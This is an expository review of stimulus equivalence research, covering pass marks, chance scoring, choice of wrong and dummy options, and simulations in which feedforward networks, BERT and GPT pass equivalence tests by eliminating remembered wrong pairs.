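With two classes, there are only two ways to pair the items one-to-one, so a made-up pairing has a 1 in 2 chance of matching the planned one. The chance is 1 in 6 with three classes and 1 in 24 with four. Adding trials does not lower these chances, because the learner repeats the same pairing on every trial. On the 16-trial test, a person who guesses afresh on each trial passes about 0.2 per cent of the time, while a person who makes up a pairing passes about half the time. Testing the same items in the opposite direction adds little, since someone who puts C1 with A1 will probably put A1 with C1 as well.

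Adding a third class cuts the chance of matching all the classes correctly by luck from 1 in 2 to 1 in 6, whether or not it changes how people learn. This is a better reason for using more classes than the argument about rejection.

Boelens sees an advantage in the two-option format. If people mainly want to be consistent, some will consistently choose against the planned classes, and a two-option test will reveal this. He argues that with three options, planned equivalence is the only consistent policy, so researchers would never notice that people mainly wanted to be consistent. He overstates the difference. A person can still be consistently wrong with three classes, because two of the six possible pairings put every item in the wrong class. But avoiding the planned answer no longer determines the choice, since two other options remain.

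To check whether a pass depends on training, a designer can do the following:

- Counterbalance the pairs. Half the participants learn A1-B1 and A2-B2, and the other half learn A1-B2 and A2-B1. If training is responsible, the two groups will give opposite answers on the same symmetry trials. A preference for pairing shapes that look alike would push both groups towards the same answers.
- Assign the items to classes at random for each participant. Boelens notes that this works in much the same way as counterbalancing.
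- Repeat the whole procedure with new items. A person who makes up a separate pairing for each of five two-class sets will match all five plans only 1 time in 32.
- Count the scores near zero. If made-up pairings were producing the passes in a two-class test, about as many people would reverse the planned classes as match them.

Saunders and colleagues report each person's scores, which allows the last check. In their first experiment, people passed 47 of the 72 two-option sets, and only one set ended with a score near zero. Lucky pairings can therefore explain very few of the passes, unless the drawings happened to favour the planned pairs.

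### Scoring each relation and each sample separately

A learner can reach the overall pass mark even if they have not learned one of the relations, which Sidman gave as another reason to distrust two options. A learner who always picks B1 after A1 but guesses after A2 can expect to score 75 per cent. Boelens replies that careful researchers already set a separate pass mark for each sample. He cites Lynch and Green (1991), who presented each of two samples eight times per block and required at least 31 correct choices out of 32 over two consecutive blocks.

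Requiring a passing score for each sample also makes the 16-trial test stricter. A learner who knows A1 but guesses after A2 needs only six correct guesses out of eight to reach 14, which happens 14 per cent of the time. If the designer requires seven out of eight on each sample, the learner's chance of passing drops to 3.5 per cent. The designer can also use separate scores to spot a learner who picks the same comparison after every sample, because that learner scores 50 per cent overall, like a guesser, but 100 per cent on one sample and zero on the other.

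Each relation should be scored separately for the same reason. In Saunders and colleagues' largest sets, each untaught pair appeared only once in each direction among the 24 trials. A person could get B1-C1 wrong both ways and still score 92 per cent. Their limit of one error per relation addresses this problem.

### One set of results at three pass marks

Silvestre and colleagues, in *Comparing delayed matching to sample with three variations of the training‐IRAP*, scored the same data at three pass marks, which shows how much the choice of mark matters. They taught 68 university students two classes of five abstract shapes as a linear series (AB, BC, CD, DE), then tested EA, DA, EB, CA and DB with 24 trials each. To pass, a student had to reach the mark on all five tested relations and keep getting at least 14 of 16 taught trials right between the tests.

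There were four groups of 17. One group did ordinary two-option matching, with a two-second gap between the sample and the options. The others used versions of the training-IRAP, a task in which the student sees a pair of shapes and chooses the word "Same" or "Different". The standard version required quick answers and made students correct their errors. A modified version dropped both requirements, and a delayed version of that added the two-second gap. The numbers of students who passed were:

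| Group (17 students each) | 22 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a delay | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard training-IRAP | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Modified training-IRAP | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Delayed modified training-IRAP | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| All students | 35 | 43 | 45 |

The groups differed significantly at the strictest mark but not at the other two. A claim that one kind of training produces more equivalence than another would therefore depend on whether the researcher allowed two or four errors in 24.

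Guessing can't explain the extra passes at the lower marks. On a single relation, a guesser reaches 22 about 1 time in 56,000, 20 about 1 time in 1,300 and 19 about 1 time in 300, and these students had to reach the mark five times. Haste is a more plausible explanation, at least in the standard group, where passes rose from three to eight. Silvestre and colleagues found that this group's median response time on the tests was 1.8 seconds, against 2.4 seconds in the modified group, although the tests had no time limit. The group may have kept the habit of answering fast and made a few more mistakes as a result.

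A student who has learned only half of what a test covers is much more likely to reach the lower pass marks. For example, one who knows what goes with E1 but guesses after E2 has a 2 per cent chance of scoring at least 22 on the EA test, but a 39 per cent chance of scoring at least 19. Silvestre and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in the "Same" or "Different" training by allowing no more than one error on each kind of trial. Each kind came up only six times in a block, so two errors on one kind would have meant 67 per cent correct.

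Most of the students who failed in the matching group made errors on the same relations, which no pass mark would have revealed. Seven of the group's 17 students failed even with a pass mark of 19. Five of these seven scored no more than 2 out of 24 on each of EA, CA and DB, the three relations on which derived rejection predicts errors. Three of the five also scored at least 23 on both DA and EB, where it predicts success. Across all five relations, these three would have scored between 38 and 45 per cent, which looks like slightly unlucky guessing.

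Silvestre and colleagues conclude that these three students may have learned by rejection. The students are unlikely to have made up pairings instead, because a student who made up a new pairing for each of the five tests would produce this exact pattern 1 time in 32, and three of the seven students who failed produced it.

The other two students are harder to classify. Derived rejection should produce high scores on both DA and EB, but one student scored 18 on DA and 1 on EB, and the other scored 24 and 2. Silvestre and colleagues leave both cases open. The EB scores are too low to come from guessing, but they could come from a pairing the students made up or from a mixture of selecting and rejecting in training.

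## Choosing the wrong options so that training does not give away the answers

Suppose a test trial has A1 as the sample and D1, D2 and D3 as the options. A learner who remembers that D2 and D3 were wrong after A1 can pick D1 without knowing anything about it. Neither a stricter pass mark nor a third option prevents this. The designer has to plan training so that A1 never appears with D2 or D3.

Researchers usually take the wrong options from the same set as the correct one. When A1 is the sample and B1 is correct, the wrong options are B2, B3 and B4. Carrillo and colleagues call these options standard. What they call biased options can be any item from any other class, so A1 and B1 might appear with D4 and C3. Biased options give a researcher many more training trials from the same taught pairs, which can help in training a neural network. They also teach the learner a great deal about what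 A1 does not go with.

### Networks that passed with only one training structure

Carrillo and Betancort (2023), in *Differences of Training Structures on Stimulus Class Formation in Computational Agents*, trained feedforward networks, in which signals travel through layers of simple units in one direction only, on a task with four classes of three items. They built four networks of different shapes and trained each on all three training structures, for a total of twelve runs. A trial could include any three options as long as exactly one belonged to the sample's class, so the wrong options were biased. The networks could decline to answer, which was the right response when no option fitted the sample.

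None of the networks formed equivalence classes. After AB and BC training, the two networks with the widest layers matched B items to themselves and A items to C items. They failed the tests for CA, both symmetry relations, and reflexivity with A and C items. After one-to-many or many-to-one training, no network showed any untaught relation.

In the linear series, B is the only item that changes role, since it is an option on AB trials and the sample on BC trials. Carrillo and Betancort suggest that this may have helped the networks to form an abstract feature. But a network could have produced the results with all three structures by following a simpler rule, which is to pick an option that has sometimes been correct and has never been wrong with the current sample. In the linear series, the samples in training were A and B, and the correct options were B and C. Pairing each sample with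 each correct option gives the taught pairs, AB and BC, and the two untaught pairs that the networks got right, AC and BB. One-to-many training (AB, AC) has only A as a sample, and many-to-one training (AC, BC) has only C as a correct option, so in both cases the same method gives only the taught pairs.

A further check in the same study supports this reading. Carrillo and Betancort gave the linear series to seven standard machine-learning programs, and only k-nearest neighbours, which copies its answer from the most similar training trials, got any reflexivity or transitivity trials right. It too had some success on BB and AC, scoring 0.457 out of 1 on each. A program that only compares new trials with stored ones is unlikely to have formed a class.

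Carrillo and Betancort (2024), in *Testing Stimulus Equivalence in Transformer-Based Agents*, ran the next simulations with transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They tested BERT, which processes a whole sequence at once, and GPT, which processes each symbol using only the ones before it. There were again twelve runs, covering both designs, all three structures, and training with or without wrong options from the other classes. Both models learned the taught pairs every time, but they passed the equivalence tests only after a linear series in which the wrong options came from the other classes.

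Carrillo and Betancort suspected that the transformers were following rules about which pairs to reject. But these simulations also used biased options, so they could not show whether the transformers would have passed with standard ones.

### Comparing standard and biased options

In 2025 Carrillo and colleagues varied the wrong options. They used four classes of six items, labelled A to F, with three options on every trial. The linear series taught AB, BC, CD, DE and EF. One-to-many training taught AB, AC, AD, AE and AF, and many-to-one training taught the same five pairs in the opposite direction. Each structure taught 20 correct pairs across the four classes.

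The 18 training conditions combined three choices:

- The training structure was a linear series, one-to-many or many-to-one.
- Training gave information about both correct and wrong pairs, about correct pairs only, or about wrong pairs only. To withhold one kind, the researchers replaced the wrong or the correct options with dummy stimuli, which belonged to no class.
- The wrong options were standard or biased.

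The four learners were a feedforward network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units, a BERT, a GPT and a benchmark agent, which is a simple program that uses only the suspected shortcut. Each went through every condition once, making 72 runs in total. Carrillo and colleagues used small versions of the two transformers and trained them from scratch only on these trials. Each learner had to score 90 per cent in training before it was tested, and needed the same score to pass a test. The researchers also recorded scores above 70 per cent as near passes.

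The test trials always had standard wrong options, whichever kind the learner had trained with, so differences between conditions must come from training or chance. The transitivity test included trials in both directions, such as AC and CA, so it also tested symmetry and transitivity combined.

The benchmark agent is the table of stored pairs from the first section, in which 0 marks a wrong pair and about 0.5 an unseen one. On the trial with A1 as the sample and D1, D2 and D3 as the options, its entries depend on the training:

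| Pair | Entry after standard training | Entry after biased training |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and D1 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| A1 and D2 | about 0.5 | 0 |
| A1 and D3 | about 0.5 | 0 |

These entries are for the linear series. After standard training the agent has to guess. After biased training it picks D1 every time.

### Predicting the score that elimination should earn

Carrillo and colleagues ran the benchmark agent to find out what the shortcut earns. Its expected score can also be worked out from the design alone, before anyone runs anything. Let k be the share of test trials on which training has already paired the sample with both wrong options. The agent gets all of these right. On the rest it has a 1 in 3 chance, so its expected score is

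k + (1 − k)/3.

With standard options, k is zero for every untaught relation in all three structures, so the expected score on each is 33 per cent. In the linear series, for example, the agent knows that B2, B3 and B4 are wrong after A1, but only the taught AB trials offer them after A1.

With biased options, every item that served as a sample in training has appeared with every item of the other classes. The value of k is then simply the share of test trials whose sample was also a sample in training:

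- **Linear series.** Only the F items were never samples. They are the sample on one of the six kinds of reflexivity trial (FF), one of the five kinds of symmetry trial (FE) and four of the twenty kinds of transitivity trial (FA, FB, FC and FD). This makes k 5/6, 4/5 and 4/5, and the expected scores are 89, 87 and 87 per cent.
- **Many-to-one.** Only the A items were never samples. They are the sample on one kind of reflexivity trial, on all the symmetry trials and on none of the transitivity trials. The expected scores are 89, 33 and 100 per cent.
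- **One-to-many.** The A items were the only samples, so the agent can eliminate the wrong options on AA trials and nowhere else. The expected scores are 44, 33 and 33 per cent.

One-to-many training gives away few test answers because biased options add few wrong pairs to it. In the linear series and in many-to-one training, where 20 items serve as samples, biased options increase the number of wrong pairs in training from 60 to 360. In one-to-many training, only four items serve as samples, so the number rises only from 60 to 72. The 12 extra pairs, such as A1 with A2, help learners only on AA trials.

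In the linear series, elimination falls just short of the 90 per cent pass mark only because each class has as few as six items. In a longer class, the last item is the sample on a smaller share of the test trials. With eight items per class, the expected scores would be 92, 90 and 90 per cent, enough for an agent that had derived nothing to pass all three tests.

### How the learners scored

For training that gave both kinds of information with biased options, the expected and actual scores were as follows, in per cent:

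| Structure and test | Expected from elimination | Benchmark agent | Feedforward network | BERT | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear series: reflexivity | 89 | 88 | 89 | 99 | 72 |
| Linear series: symmetry | 87 | 95 | 87 | 97 | 96 |
| Linear series: transitivity | 87 | 86 | 87 | 95 | 84 |
| Many-to-one: reflexivity | 89 | 93 | 84 | 34 | 33 |
| Many-to-one: symmetry | 33 | 23 | 34 | 30 | 39 |
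| Many-to-one: transitivity | 100 | 100 | 93 | 36 | 34 |
| One-to-many: reflexivity | 44 | 35 | 44 | 34 | 36 |
| One-to-many: symmetry | 33 | 28 | 31 | 13 | 52 |
| One-to-many: transitivity | 33 | 32 | 32 | 27 | 40 |

The feedforward network scored within seven points of the expected score on all nine tests, and matched it after rounding in the linear series. After standard training, its scores fell between 30 and 35 per cent. This contrast is the best evidence in the study that the network was choosing by elimination. The taught pairs and test trials were the same in both conditions, so a network that had linked A1 to C1 through B1 should have passed in both.

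The benchmark agent's scores differ more from the expected scores than the network's do. On symmetry in the linear series, for example, it scored 95 per cent. This is because the small random differences that break its ties stay fixed, so it makes the same choice whenever the same options come up. In the symmetry test, it had to guess only when the sample was F1, F2, F3 or F4. Its score therefore depended on how the E items happened to rank for those four samples, however many trials the test contained. If every combination of wrong options comes up equally often, an agent that guesses this way will score 95 per cent or more about 1 time in 20. The 23 per cent on symmetry after many-to-one training is also an ordinary result, since scores there typically vary by about 9 points around 33.

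A single run of a benchmark agent therefore gives only a rough estimate of the score the shortcut produces. A designer should either calculate the expected score or run the agent many times with different starting values and report the range.

Only six of the 72 runs reached 90 per cent on any of the three tests, and all six used biased options. Three were runs of the benchmark agent. The other three were runs of BERT and GPT in the linear series and of the feedforward network in many-to-one training. Of the six, only the BERT run passed all three tests.

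Carrillo and colleagues had decided that a learner with real equivalence classes should pass across the conditions and outperform the benchmark agent. No network did this, and the researchers conclude that the networks probably relied on stored associations, as the benchmark agent does. The feedforward network's scores fit that conclusion well, but the transformers' fit it less well. After many-to-one training with biased options, a learner using elimination would have scored 89 per cent on reflexivity and 100 per cent on transitivity. BERT and GPT had seen all the wrong pairs they needed for this, but they scored between 33 and 36 per cent on both tests, so they evidently did not use those pairs.

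### Whether BERT did more than eliminate

BERT scored higher in the linear series than it should have by elimination alone. Even if it got every trial right that elimination can solve, it must also have got about 94 per cent of the FF trials right, 85 per cent of the FE trials and 75 per cent of the remaining trials with F as the sample. The benchmark agent can only guess on these trials.

One possible explanation is that BERT stored pairs without regard to order. Such a learner could use what it knew about F1 as an option after sample A2 when F1 was the sample and A2 an option. In the linear series, its expected scores would be 89 per cent on reflexivity and 100 per cent on symmetry and transitivity. It would have reversed its taught pairs, which is what symmetry tests are meant to detect, but it would not have linked any items through a node.

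GPT's scores after standard training suggest that a learner can ignore order to some extent. With standard options, a learner that ignores order should score 100 per cent on symmetry and 33 per cent on the other two tests. GPT scored 62 per cent on symmetry after linear-series training, 82 per cent after many-to-one training and 64 per cent after one-to-many training, well above the 33 per cent expected from one-way elimination. It scored no more than 33 per cent on the other tests. BERT's symmetry scores were less consistent, at 56, 4 and 3 per cent.

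Storing pairs in both directions does not explain BERT's 99 per cent on reflexivity, because training never showed two F items together. The result depends on only four items, and an agent that broke ties as the benchmark agent does would choose correctly for all four on every trial about 1 time in 256. A network's guesses may be less independent than such an agent's, since one chance feature of its starting weights can affect several items at once. BERT may also have learned something general about which items belong together.

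Carrillo and colleagues ran each network once per condition and acknowledge that different starting weights could have produced different results. A single run is not enough to tell luck from generalisation. Twenty runs of BERT on the linear series would show whether it regularly gets the FF trials right. If it does, the next step would be to repeat the runs with standard options, with which BERT scored 9 per cent on reflexivity and 30 per cent on transitivity in its one run.

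Carrillo and colleagues also tried training the learners on all the pairs that shared one sample, giving the full set of tests, and then moving on to the next sample. The learners answered accurately on test trials with samples they had trained on, but failed on trials whose samples had appeared only as comparisons in training. Elimination predicts this pattern, which counts against the idea that the networks generalised to new samples. The feedforward network, however, was bound to fail on those trials because it has a separate input for each item in each position, so training never adjusted the connections for an F item in the sample's position.

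Some of the transformers scored too low to have been guessing. After standard training with both kinds of information, GPT scored between 2 and 4 per cent on reflexivity in all three structures, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. It may have learned to avoid an option identical to the sample. It may also have given answers outside the options, because its vocabulary included the names of the items as well as the three possible responses. In 2024 Carrillo and Betancort reported that their transformers sometimes hallucinated. Counting invalid answers separately from wrong choices would show which happened.

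### Dummy stimuli that gave away the training trials

When dummy stimuli replaced the wrong options, no network scored above 36 per cent on any test. This seems at first to show that networks need wrong pairs to pass. Carrillo and colleagues take it as a sign of how much the networks depended on information about what to reject.

However, the dummies in these conditions were always wrong, so a network could get every training trial right by picking the only option that was not a dummy, without learning that B1 goes with A1 or even using the sample. Such a network would have had to guess on the test trials, which contained no dummies.

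The opposite condition suggests that this is what happened. When dummies replaced the correct options, a network only had to pick the dummy to be correct. Biased training of this kind still included every wrong pair that elimination requires. The benchmark agent scored 85, 88 and 85 per cent after the linear series, and 89, 45 and 100 per cent after many-to-one training, but the three networks scored between 30 and 36 per cent on the same tests. They had made almost no errors in training, yet they had not stored the wrong pairs. Their failure in the other dummy condition is therefore weak evidence about what networks can do with correct pairs alone, since they may never have learned those pairs. The comparison between standard and biased options does not have this problem, because it involves no dummies.

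### People and one-to-many training

These networks did best after the linear series and worst after one-to-many training, which is almost the reverse of how people perform. *Emergence of large equivalence classes as a function of training structures* (Ayres-Pereira and Arntzen, 2019) reviews several experiments in which people formed classes less often after a linear series than after either of the other structures. Menéndez, Sánchez and colleagues (2017) also found, in *Effects of Mixed Training Structures on Equivalence Class Formation*, that people performed better with one-to-many and many-to-one training than with the two other structures tested.

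Which of the two better structures works best varies between studies. Many-to-one training has tended to do better in experiments with two classes, but one-to-many training did as well or slightly better in experiments with three, including Arntzen and Hansen (2011), *Training structures and the formation of equivalence classes*.

In their own experiment, Ayres-Pereira and Arntzen taught 34 adults three classes of seven items, using each structure with half of the adults. The wrong options were standard. The test had 54 symmetry trials and 270 trials that combined symmetry and transitivity, and the pass mark was 95 per cent on each part. In each group, 15 of the 17 people passed, one of them on the second attempt.

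By the same calculation, elimination from remembered pairs should earn 33 per cent on the 270 combined trials in either group, even for a person who remembers pairs in both directions. After one-to-many training, a person knows which B, C, D, E, F and G items are wrong after each A item. This does not help on a test trial with B1 as the sample and C1, C2 and C3 as the options, because B1 was never a sample in training. After many-to-one training, B1 had been a sample, but only with A items as options. The people who passed got at least 256 of the 270 right, so they had related the items through A in some way. In the one-to-many group, they did so with samples that had been only options in training. The networks failed on trials of this kind.

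The experiment also tested the discrimination analysis, a well-known explanation that Saunders and Green proposed in 1999 for why training structure affects people's test results. It assumes that a learner can match items on a test only after learning to tell them apart. Many-to-one training requires the learner to tell every item from every other, but one-to-many training does not require telling B items from C items, so it should lead to more failures, especially with large classes. Ayres-Pereira and Arntzen found no difference in pass rates with classes of seven. The analysis may still be right about what a learner needs, since adults may learn to tell the items apart without help from the training.

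In *A descriptive analysis of baseline and equivalence‐class performances*, Ayres-Pereira and Arntzen (2021) looked for features of training associated with accurate test performance in 42 adults who learned classes of nine. In the many-to-one group, people who needed more training trials tended to score lower on the test. In the one-to-many group, people who earned more rewards on trials with the node as the sample tended to score higher. People in the one-to-many group were more likely to neglect some options early in training.

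Carrillo and colleagues acknowledge the contrast with people, citing Arntzen's review *Training and testing parameters in formation of stimulus equivalence* (2012), among other work. The contrast can help show whether a learner is using elimination. If the learner does better after training structures that reveal more wrong pairs, and worse after those that reveal fewer, elimination is a likely cause. If it does well with standard options after one-to-many training, elimination from remembered pairs cannot explain its success.

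### Auditing the wrong options before training

A designer can check a set of wrong options with a spreadsheet before any learner sees it. The check takes six steps:

1. List every sample and comparison that will appear together in training, and mark each pair as right or wrong. Keep the order, so that A1 with B2 and B2 with A1 have separate entries.
2. List every test trial with its sample and all its options. Look up each option in the first list and mark it as right, wrong or unseen with that sample.
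3. Work out the chance of a correct choice on each trial. If the correct option is unseen, this is 1/(n − e), as before, with e of the n options marked as wrong. If the correct option is already marked as right, the trial tests memory and does not belong among the untaught relations.
4. Average these chances for each relation, and again for each sample within a relation. An average over the whole test can hide a leak that affects only some of the samples.
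5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the order of the pairs ignored. Symmetry trials will now come out at 100 per cent in any ordinary design, because they reverse taught pairs. The transitivity trials should still be at chance.
6. Count how often each item is right and how often it is wrong across the whole of training. If an item is always right or always wrong, like the dummies in the simulations, a learner can get those trials right without looking at the sample.

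The audit matters most when software draws the wrong options at random from a large pool. Suppose a linear series has four classes of six items, and each training trial shows two wrong options drawn from the 18 items in the other classes. After five training trials with a given sample, a learner who remembers every wrong pair would score 54 per cent on average on test trials with that sample. The figure rises to 72 per cent after ten trials and 91 per cent after twenty. In the 2019 experiment by Ayres-Pereira and Arntzen, the median person in the many-to-one group had about 25 training trials with each sample before reaching the first criterion. If the wrong options had been drawn at random from a pool, that person would have seen about 98 per cent of the possible wrong pairs. People will not remember every wrong pair, though a network might, so these figures are upper limits for human learners.

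If the audit finds a leak, the simplest repair is to go back to standard options, which Carrillo and colleagues recommend for the linear series and for many-to-one training. For simulations that need a large number of training trials, they suggest biased options with one-to-many training, where the extra wrong pairs do little harm. Leaving the A items out of the pool of wrong options removes the remaining leak. Training can then mix B, C, D, E and F items freely on each trial, and the learner sees only the 60 wrong pairs that standard training would have shown.

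Some designers will want to teach extra wrong pairs, for instance because Plazas and Peña found that students who knew the wrong pairs poorly seldom formed classes. These designers can teach some wrong pairs and save others for the test. With four classes, training might present A1 with C2 as a wrong option, while the AC test offers C1 with C3 and C4 as the wrong options. The learner then practices rejecting an item from another class, but has not already learned whether to choose or reject any of the options on the test.

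## Using dummy stimuli to withhold one kind of information

A designer can use dummy stimuli as the wrong options in training, which keeps all the wrong pairs out of training instead of saving only some for the test. In 1992, Carrigan and Sidman proposed replacing either the wrong or the correct comparisons with dummies to make people learn only by selecting or only by rejecting. In later experiments, most people who never saw items from other classes as wrong options failed to form equivalence classes, and researchers disagree about why.

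### What each kind of training teaches

In the table, X stands for any dummy, and the correct option comes first.

| Training | Options after A1 | What the trials teach about A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | B1, B2 | B1 is right and B2 is wrong |
| Select-only | B1, X | B1 is right |
| Reject-only | X, B2 | B2 is wrong |
| Detached | B1, X on some trials and X, B2 on others | Both facts, on separate trials |
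| Semi-standard | B1, B2, X | B1 is right and B2 is wrong, but nothing about B3 |

After select-only training, a learner has not learned that any real item is wrong after A1. Eliminating items from memory would therefore produce only chance scores on the untaught relations, so a learner who passes must have used the right pairs. Carrigan and Sidman predict that these learners will pass every test. They predict the reversed pattern after reject-only training, with scores near zero on reflexivity and one-node trials.

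Plazas devised detached training to make people learn both kinds of relation. If selecting and rejecting lead to incompatible classes, people who have learned both should respond inconsistently on the tests. But the procedure doesn't quite force them to learn both. A learner can get all the dummy trials right with the rule "after A1, pick B1, and if B1 is missing, pick the dummy", which requires no knowledge of B2.

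### When dummies replace every wrong option

Plazas and Peña taught students to match Greek letters (A) to Hebrew letters (B) and Arabic letters (C), with three classes and three options per trial. In their first experiment, five students had standard training, and another five had training in which the wrong options on every trial were the same two dummies, X1 and X2. On the test trials linking B and C items through A, the students with standard training scored at least 78 per cent, while those trained with dummies scored between 22 and 50 per cent. Chance was 33 per cent.

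A student in this group, like the networks trained with dummies, could get every training trial right by avoiding X1 and X2, without using the sample. Some students apparently did this. Two of the five, and four of the ten in the dummy group of the next experiment, made no errors in their first block of 15 AC trials, although the C items were new to them. Without the shortcut, even a student who learned each pair from a single trial would have had to guess correctly the first time each of the three pairs appeared, a 1 in 27 chance.

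In the second experiment, with ten students per group, Plazas and Peña added a check before the equivalence tests, in which the dummy group saw A1 as the sample and B1, B2 and B3 as the options. All three options had been correct during training, so a student had to use the sample to choose between them. Six of the ten students got at least 9 of the 12 check trials right, so they had evidently learned the pairs. Only one of those six formed classes, which required at least 75 per cent on both the symmetry trials and the combined trials. In the standard group, six of ten formed classes.

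The third experiment used six dummies and varied which two appeared with each taught pair. No student now mastered the AC pairs in a single block. Seven of the ten passed the check, but again only one formed classes. Over the two experiments, 13 students trained with dummies passed the check, and two of them formed classes. Six of the 13 made no errors on the check, and only one of these six formed classes, so poor knowledge of the right pairs can't explain most of the failures.

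### Putting some of the wrong pairs back

The third experiment also had a semi-standard group, in which one wrong option came from another class and the other was a dummy. Seven of these ten students formed classes. They seem to have treated the task as a choice between two options and ignored the dummies. When Plazas and Peña replaced the correct option with a new item, students who made errors mostly picked the dummy, although it had been wrong throughout training. Only the three students who did not form classes picked the item from another class more often than the dummy.

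Two larger studies varied the training structure and the number of wrong options from other classes. In *Effects of Between-classes Negative Relations Training on Equivalence Class Formation* (Plazas and Villamil, 2016), 90 students trained with two, one or no such options per trial, and 12 dummies rotated through the remaining places. Plazas and Villamil's *Efecto del entrenamiento de relaciones negativas entre-clases y estructuras de entrenamiento*, from the same year, made a similar comparison with 72 students and six dummies. To count as having formed classes in either study, students had to get at least 10 out of 12 correct on symmetry trials and at least 10 out of 12 on trials linking items through a node.

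| Students who formed classes | Standard | Semi-standard | Dummies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plazas and Peña, three experiments, 75 per cent mark | 11 of 15 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 25 |
| Plazas and Villamil, 90 students | 23 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Plazas and Villamil, 72 students | 18 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Overall, 75 per cent of students formed classes after standard training, 47 per cent after semi-standard training and 10 per cent after training with dummies only. Plazas and Villamil found that, with dummies, few students formed classes after many-to-one training, just as few did after one-to-many training. Plazas and Peña had suspected that one-to-many training was partly responsible for the low rate, because with dummies it never shows the B items side by side, whereas the tests do. Dummy training worked best with the linear series in the 90-student study, but in the other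 study none of the eight students who had dummies and a linear series formed classes.

Plazas and Villamil concluded from the 90-student study that all three kinds of training produced equally strong select control. Their check was easier to pass than Plazas and Peña's, because B1 appeared with either two new items or a new item and a blank. On the trials with two new items, B1 was the only option that had ever earned a reward, so a student could pick it without looking at the sample, as Plazas and Villamil concede. This objection is weaker for the trials with a blank, because students had earned rewards in an earlier phase for picking a blank that covered the correct option. But B1 was still the only option that had earned a reward while the students were learning the AB pairs. Some of the 48 failures after dummy training in the two studies may therefore come from students who never learned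 the pairs. Plazas and Peña's smaller study is better evidence on this point because its check was stricter.

### Teaching the two kinds of relation separately

Plazas (2024) used two classes and two options, with one-to-many training (AB, AC). Eight students had standard training, which took 148 trials on average, and eight had detached training, which took 495. To pass, a student needed 16 of 18 on reflexivity and 14 of 16 on both symmetry and transitivity. The transitivity trials linked B and C items through A. Seven students in the standard group and four in the detached group passed all three tests. With such small groups, a gap this large would arise by chance about 28 per cent of the time.

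The other four detached students failed in quite different ways:

- One picked the odd item on 17 of 18 reflexivity trials and then made no errors on symmetry or transitivity.
- One scored 1 of 18 on reflexivity, 3 of 16 on symmetry and 0 of 16 on transitivity. Derived rejection predicts success on symmetry, so it doesn't fit. The student may have formed the planned classes and then avoided their members.
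- One changed rules partway through the tests. On transitivity, this student followed the reject pattern for seven trials and the select pattern on eight of the last nine. The total of 8 out of 16 looks like guessing, and only the order of the answers reveals the change.
- One gave inconsistent answers on symmetry and transitivity while also forgetting the taught relations.

In a second experiment, 14 students received either select-only or reject-only training, and one in the select-only group dropped out. All six who finished select-only training passed symmetry and transitivity, but three failed reflexivity, with scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 18. All eight students with standard training in the first experiment had passed reflexivity, so the type of training may explain the failures. But Plazas did not check beforehand whether the students tended to pick the odd one out.

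Only one of the seven reject-only students showed the full reversed pattern, scoring 0 of 18 on reflexivity, 15 of 16 on symmetry and 0 of 16 on transitivity. Another passed all three tests, as someone who reasoned in terms of two teams would. A third scored 0 of 16 on symmetry but 15 of 16 on transitivity, which would make sense if that student had formed the classes that Carrigan and Sidman predict, A1-B2-C2 and A2-B1-C1, but then picked stimuli from the sample's class instead of avoiding them. Plazas suggests that dummies alone are not enough to produce the reversed pattern, and that training must also direct attention to the wrong option, as Johnson and Sidman's did.

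The six select-only students did far better on the transitivity trials than the students trained with dummies in the 2016 studies. But the select-only students had only two classes to learn, and about a quarter of their training trials were standard. On those trials B2 was a wrong option after A1, so the students got some of the information that select-only training is meant to withhold. The standard trials also made it harder to get through training without using the sample. Either the small number of classes or the standard trials could explain the better results.

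### Whether select relations are enough

Carrigan and Sidman hold that people can form classes from select relations alone. The best evidence for this comes from pairing-only training, which behaviour analysts call respondent-type training. People watch pairs of items and make no choices, so there are no wrong options. Plazas and Peña cite several studies in which people trained this way passed matching tests about as often as people with standard training. The best evidence against the view comes from the 11 students who passed Plazas and Peña's own strict check but didn't form classes, and from a study in which Plazas and Villamil left out part of the training.

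That study, Plazas Páez and Villamil's *A complete baseline is required for the formation of equivalence classes*, included two experiments with 16 students each. Half of the students learned all six AB and AC relations for three classes. The others learned only A1-B1, A1-C1, A2-B2 and A3-C3, so only the first class was complete. They passed symmetry on the pairs they had learned, but scored low on every relation between B and C items, including the one between B1 and C1, even though they had learned A1-B1 and A1-C1. When B3 or C2 was the sample, these students usually chose the other. Neither had been a correct choice in training, so the students were probably choosing by exclusion.

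Rejecting does not seem to prevent planned classes from forming, since four of the detached students passed, although Plazas acknowledges that they may have learned mainly to select. In *Inducing select/reject control in a matching‐to‐sample procedure with observing response*, Grisante and colleagues (2024) also found that adults could form classes under reject control in a three-option task.

Carrillo and colleagues treat reject relations as a possible confound because their table of stored pairs could pass some tests by eliminating options. This concern doesn't apply to the students in the 2016 studies. Their wrong options were either standard ones or dummies, so stored pairs would have produced only a chance score on the untaught relations. Learning which pairs were wrong must therefore have helped these students in some way other than letting them look up the answers.

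In the most recent of these studies, *Select and reject conditional control on matching to sample and stimulus equivalence*, Plazas and colleagues (2025) argue that passing the tests does not show which of two processes produced the pass. They call success under exclusive select control "pseudoequivalence" and hold that authentic classes require select and reject control together. They compared standard, select-only, reject-only and detached training, using both the usual tests and versions in which a new item replaced the correct or the wrong option. Classes formed most often after detached training. On the trials with new items, the students who formed classes after standard training performed more like the detached group than the select-only group.

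This resemblance suggests that standard training usually teaches people to reject as well as select. It is weaker evidence that the select-only group had a different kind of class, because the groups had also learned different things about dummies, the items from outside the classes. A dummy is always wrong in select-only training, but in detached training it is right whenever the other option is wrong. A select-only student might therefore avoid a new item on the test because dummies had always been wrong, even if the student knew which class every other item belonged to.

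An earlier study, Plazas (2019), *Transfer of baseline reject control to transitivity trials*, supports the view that people who have formed classes can also reject items from other classes. People learned AB and AC relations, then had trials between B and C items in which a new item, D, replaced the correct option. Five of ten people picked D, but only one later treated the D items as class members. In a second experiment, Plazas tested for equivalence before presenting these trials. Six of the eight people who showed equivalence picked D and added it to their classes, and all six later did the same with a further set, E. Training had never marked a C item as wrong after a B item, so these people may have derived the rejections. They may also have picked D because the option they expected was missing.

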